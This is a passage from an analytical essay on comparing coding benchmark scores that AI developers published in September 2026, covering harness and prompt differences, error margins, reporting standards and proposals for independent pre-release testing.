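Comparisons with two shared models, Opus 5 and Sol, suggest that Astra is stronger than Muse Spark 1.3 on this test, even though Astra's reported score is about 8 points lower. Opus 5 scores 23 points higher in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* table than in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Sol scores nearly 29 points higher. Within Meta's table, Muse Spark is 0.7 points behind Opus 5 and 2.9 ahead of Sol. Within OpenAI's, Astra is 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5 and 23.3 ahead of Sol.

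The size of Muse Spark's lead is unknown because the test conditions did not shift every score equally. Opus 5 leads Sol by 8.8 points in OpenAI's table and by 3.6 in Meta's. A change in conditions that raised Muse Spark's score much less than the other two could reverse the order, although the tables contain no evidence of this.

### Coding scores from the first week of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 a day later, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Their published scores on DeepSWE v1.1 were 67.4%, 75.4% and 74.1%. As Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out, these look like places on one leaderboard, but they do not come from one controlled experiment. Checking the developers' own pages gives the following result:

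| Benchmark | Models and scores | Comparable? | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 (75.4), Astra (74.1) | Roughly | Margin of error for Muse Spark |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Astra (74.1), Fable 5.1 (67.4) | Not established | Harness for Fable 5.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 (75.4), Fable 5.1 (67.4) | Not established | Harness for Fable 5.1, margin of error for Muse Spark |
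| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Astra (57.9), Fable 5.1 (55.8) | Not established | Harness, effort and number of runs for Astra |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | Astra (64.5), Fable 5.1 (63.6) | No | Scores with the same prompt |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0 | Muse Spark 1.3 (88.8 on 2.1), Astra and Fable 5.1 (on 4.0) | No | Muse Spark's score on 4.0 |

The comparison between Muse Spark and Astra is the closest to a fair one. Epoch AI explains that the DeepSWE leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, counts timeouts as failures and excludes provider errors. LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, lists Astra's 74.1% as a leaderboard result in *DeepSWE 1.1*. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta ran its own model in the same harness and took its rivals' scores from the leaderboard.

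The gap of 1.3 points equals about one and a half of the 113 tasks. The June leaderboard gave margins of 4 points for Fable 5 and 6 for GPT-5.5, so the two September models are best described as level on this benchmark. Tenten also reports that Meta tested Muse Spark at maximum effort, a setting it had not yet released to users. The score may therefore be correct but not apply to what customers could buy that week.

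Fable 5.1's deficit is harder to interpret. Anthropic averaged five runs at maximum effort but doesn't name the harness for this benchmark. LLM Reference lists another DeepSWE score from Anthropic, 68.8%, dated July 24. If that score belongs to Claude Opus 5, which came out that month, then Opus 5 scored about 5 points lower in Anthropic's setup than in OpenAI's table, which lists 73.7%. Fable 5.1 would trail Opus 5 by 1.4 points in Anthropic's setup instead of the 6.3 that OpenAI's table suggests, so much of its apparent weakness could come from the testing conditions.

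Anthropic offers another explanation. After reading failed attempts, it concluded that the hidden tests sometimes rejected valid solutions from Fable 5.1 because they were more thorough than the task required. This may be right, but Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, and the same tests may have rejected valid solutions from the other models.

Anthropic discloses much more for Terminal-Bench 4.0. It used Claude Code as the harness, with maximum effort and 15 attempts at each of the 66 tasks, and it reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model. For Fable 5.1, the usual formula gives 1.6 if all 990 attempts are independent, so Anthropic seems to have treated repeated attempts at one task as separate tasks. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is about 3.8 points. Astra's lead of 2.1 points could then easily be due to chance,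 even if the test conditions matched.

The result also depends on which version of the model is compared. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1, which is publicly available, but lower than Mythos 5.1, which has restricted access.

OpenAI seems to have revised this row of its table after publication. Vellum, a software company, recorded 42.0% for Fable 5, which was Anthropic's own result. OpenAI's page later showed 44.5%, which matches the public leaderboard score that Anthropic quotes. This change alone reduces Fable 5.1's apparent improvement over Fable 5 from 13.8 points to 11.3.

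On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and produce "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it did not optimise this prompt for the test, and a similar message is part of its Codex product. Anthropic chose to report Fable 5.1's scores without an instruction to be brief, although it had found that one reduced the model's unrequested edits. Astra's prompt could easily account for its lead of 0.9 points.

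### Removing one test or rival from OpenAI's table

OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. OpenAI's coding table has five rows with scores for both Astra and Claude Opus 5: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, two versions of FrontierCode, and a coding index from Artificial Analysis. Averaging each model's five scores is crude but enough to show how a sensitivity check works.

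| Rows included | Astra's average lead over Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| All five | 1.1 points |
| Without Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Without DeepSWE | 1.3 |
| Without FrontierCode Extended | 1.1 |
| Without FrontierCode Main | 1.4 |
| Without the Artificial Analysis index | 1.6 |

Terminal-Bench accounts for the entire average lead. Without it, Astra and Opus 5 are level to within 0.03 points.

The choice of rival affects the result even more clearly. Astra beats Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, on all five rows they share. It wins three of five against Opus 5 and three of six against Fable 5. Under a rule that admitted only each developer's newest model, Astra would have won every row it shared with a Claude model. OpenAI reported results for all three Claude models, so readers can see that Astra's advantage in coding is less consistent than that.

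These checks can't replace the missing runs, but it would be fairly easy to add one of them by testing Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent, the common harness. Harbor, a site for running agent benchmarks, lists the commands. Four full runs would cost less than $10,000 at Fable 5's June prices and would show how much of Fable 5.1's deficit remains in that harness.

### Reporting standards

Several organisations have written down what evaluators should disclose. The most detailed guidance for coding studies comes from Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, last revised in June 2026. Its eight guidelines ask researchers to:

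- declare how they used language models
- report model versions and settings
- describe the prompts and the rest of the system
- publish records of the runs
- use suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics
- include an open model as a baseline
- check model outputs against human judgement
- state the study's limitations

The guidelines separate requirements from recommendations and include a checklist modelled on CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised clinical trials. The request for an open model is particularly useful for comparisons, because a company can change a commercial model without changing its name, whereas anyone can rerun an open model years later to check whether the test setup still gives the same score.

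Research papers could be much easier to reproduce. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied their research materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results.

Other standards cover different parts of the problem. The NAAIMES guidance from government evaluators calls for a record of discarded settings. NIST's statistical guidance separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar ones. This distinction would have exposed the narrow error margin on Terminal-Bench. *Every Eval Ever*, from the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, provides a shared format for storing scores.

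None of this requires companies to complete their release tables. Baltes and colleagues wrote for researchers and their reviewers. A journal can reject a paper that ignores a checklist, but nobody has similar power over a company's launch announcement. The size of the *Every Eval Ever* collection reflects how much its contributors have gathered, not how many developers follow a standard. A format also can't fill in a harness or error margin that the original source left out.

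### Should outsiders run the tests before release?

In May 2026 the person who wrote OpenAI's post on SWE-bench Verified proposed a stronger remedy, in which independent organisations would produce the scores that appear at launch. A developer would give them access to the model at least a week before release and name the benchmarks it wanted. The testers would use a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch. If the developer preferred its own harness, the testers would run that as well and report both scores. Ideally, the testers would be nonprofits with several kinds of funders and no AI company on their boards.

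The proposal uses car crash tests as a model. Euro NCAP has published crash ratings since 1997. Manufacturers complained that its tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Participation is voluntary, but good ratings help to sell cars. Euro NCAP also changes its tests and marks ratings from different periods as incomparable, which AI developers often fail to do.

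Financial auditing is the other precedent. Companies in the United States once reported their own figures by their own methods, much as AI developers do now. The country introduced common accounting rules after the Great Depression and created a public body to oversee auditors in 2002, following corporate scandals.

Outside testing would remove many of the mismatches in the September scores, and the commitment to publish would stop developers from withholding bad results on tests they had ordered. But developers would still choose those tests, so they could run them privately first and order only the ones on which their models did well. A compulsory core set of benchmarks would prevent this.

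Some outside testing already happens before release. Fable 5.1's system card includes results from the company Proximal, which ran every model on its FrontierSWE v2 benchmark in its own harness, at maximum effort, with five attempts per task. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57, Opus 5 0.52, Fable 5 0.48 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.32. These scores are much easier to compare than the September DeepSWE figures. Readers still can't tell whether Anthropic would have featured them if its model had lost.

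The same benchmark shows why a week may be barely enough time. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each of its 34 tasks, so five attempts at every task take about 3,400 hours of running time. Testers can run tasks in parallel, but they would have little time to repeat a failed run or adapt a harness.

Weak elicitation is the main technical risk. Unlike a car's behaviour in a crash, a model's score can depend a great deal on how well the testers know the model. Developers would be right to object if an unsuitable harness made their model look weak. Reporting results from the developer's harness next to those from the common one would help, provided the testers could check the developer's harness for strategies written for the test.

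Testers also need to know that the model they receive is the one customers will get, and even the proposal describes this as hard to verify. Most outside evaluators cannot access restricted models such as Mythos 5, so testing them would require special agreements.

Independence from developers also costs money. A tester funded by several companies would depend less on any one of them than a contractor paid by a single developer does on its only client. But it might still hesitate to publish something that embarrassed them all, so public or philanthropic money would have to cover a substantial share of its budget.

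Developers could start with an easier version of the proposal, in which they agree on common methods but still run the tests themselves. Meta did part of this when it tested the first Muse Spark on SWE-bench Verified using Google's method for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including corrections to three faulty tasks. A shared method would make scores more comparable with almost no extra work, but readers would still have to trust each company to follow it properly and report every result.

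Developers have little reason to give up control of their scores while their rivals keep it. According to the proposal, the first company to accept outside testing could advertise its openness and draw attention to the others' refusal. Large customers, such as governments and companies, have more direct influence because they could require independent results before signing a contract. They could also specify the tasks, harness and budget that match their own work, so the scores would measure how well the models perform on that work.
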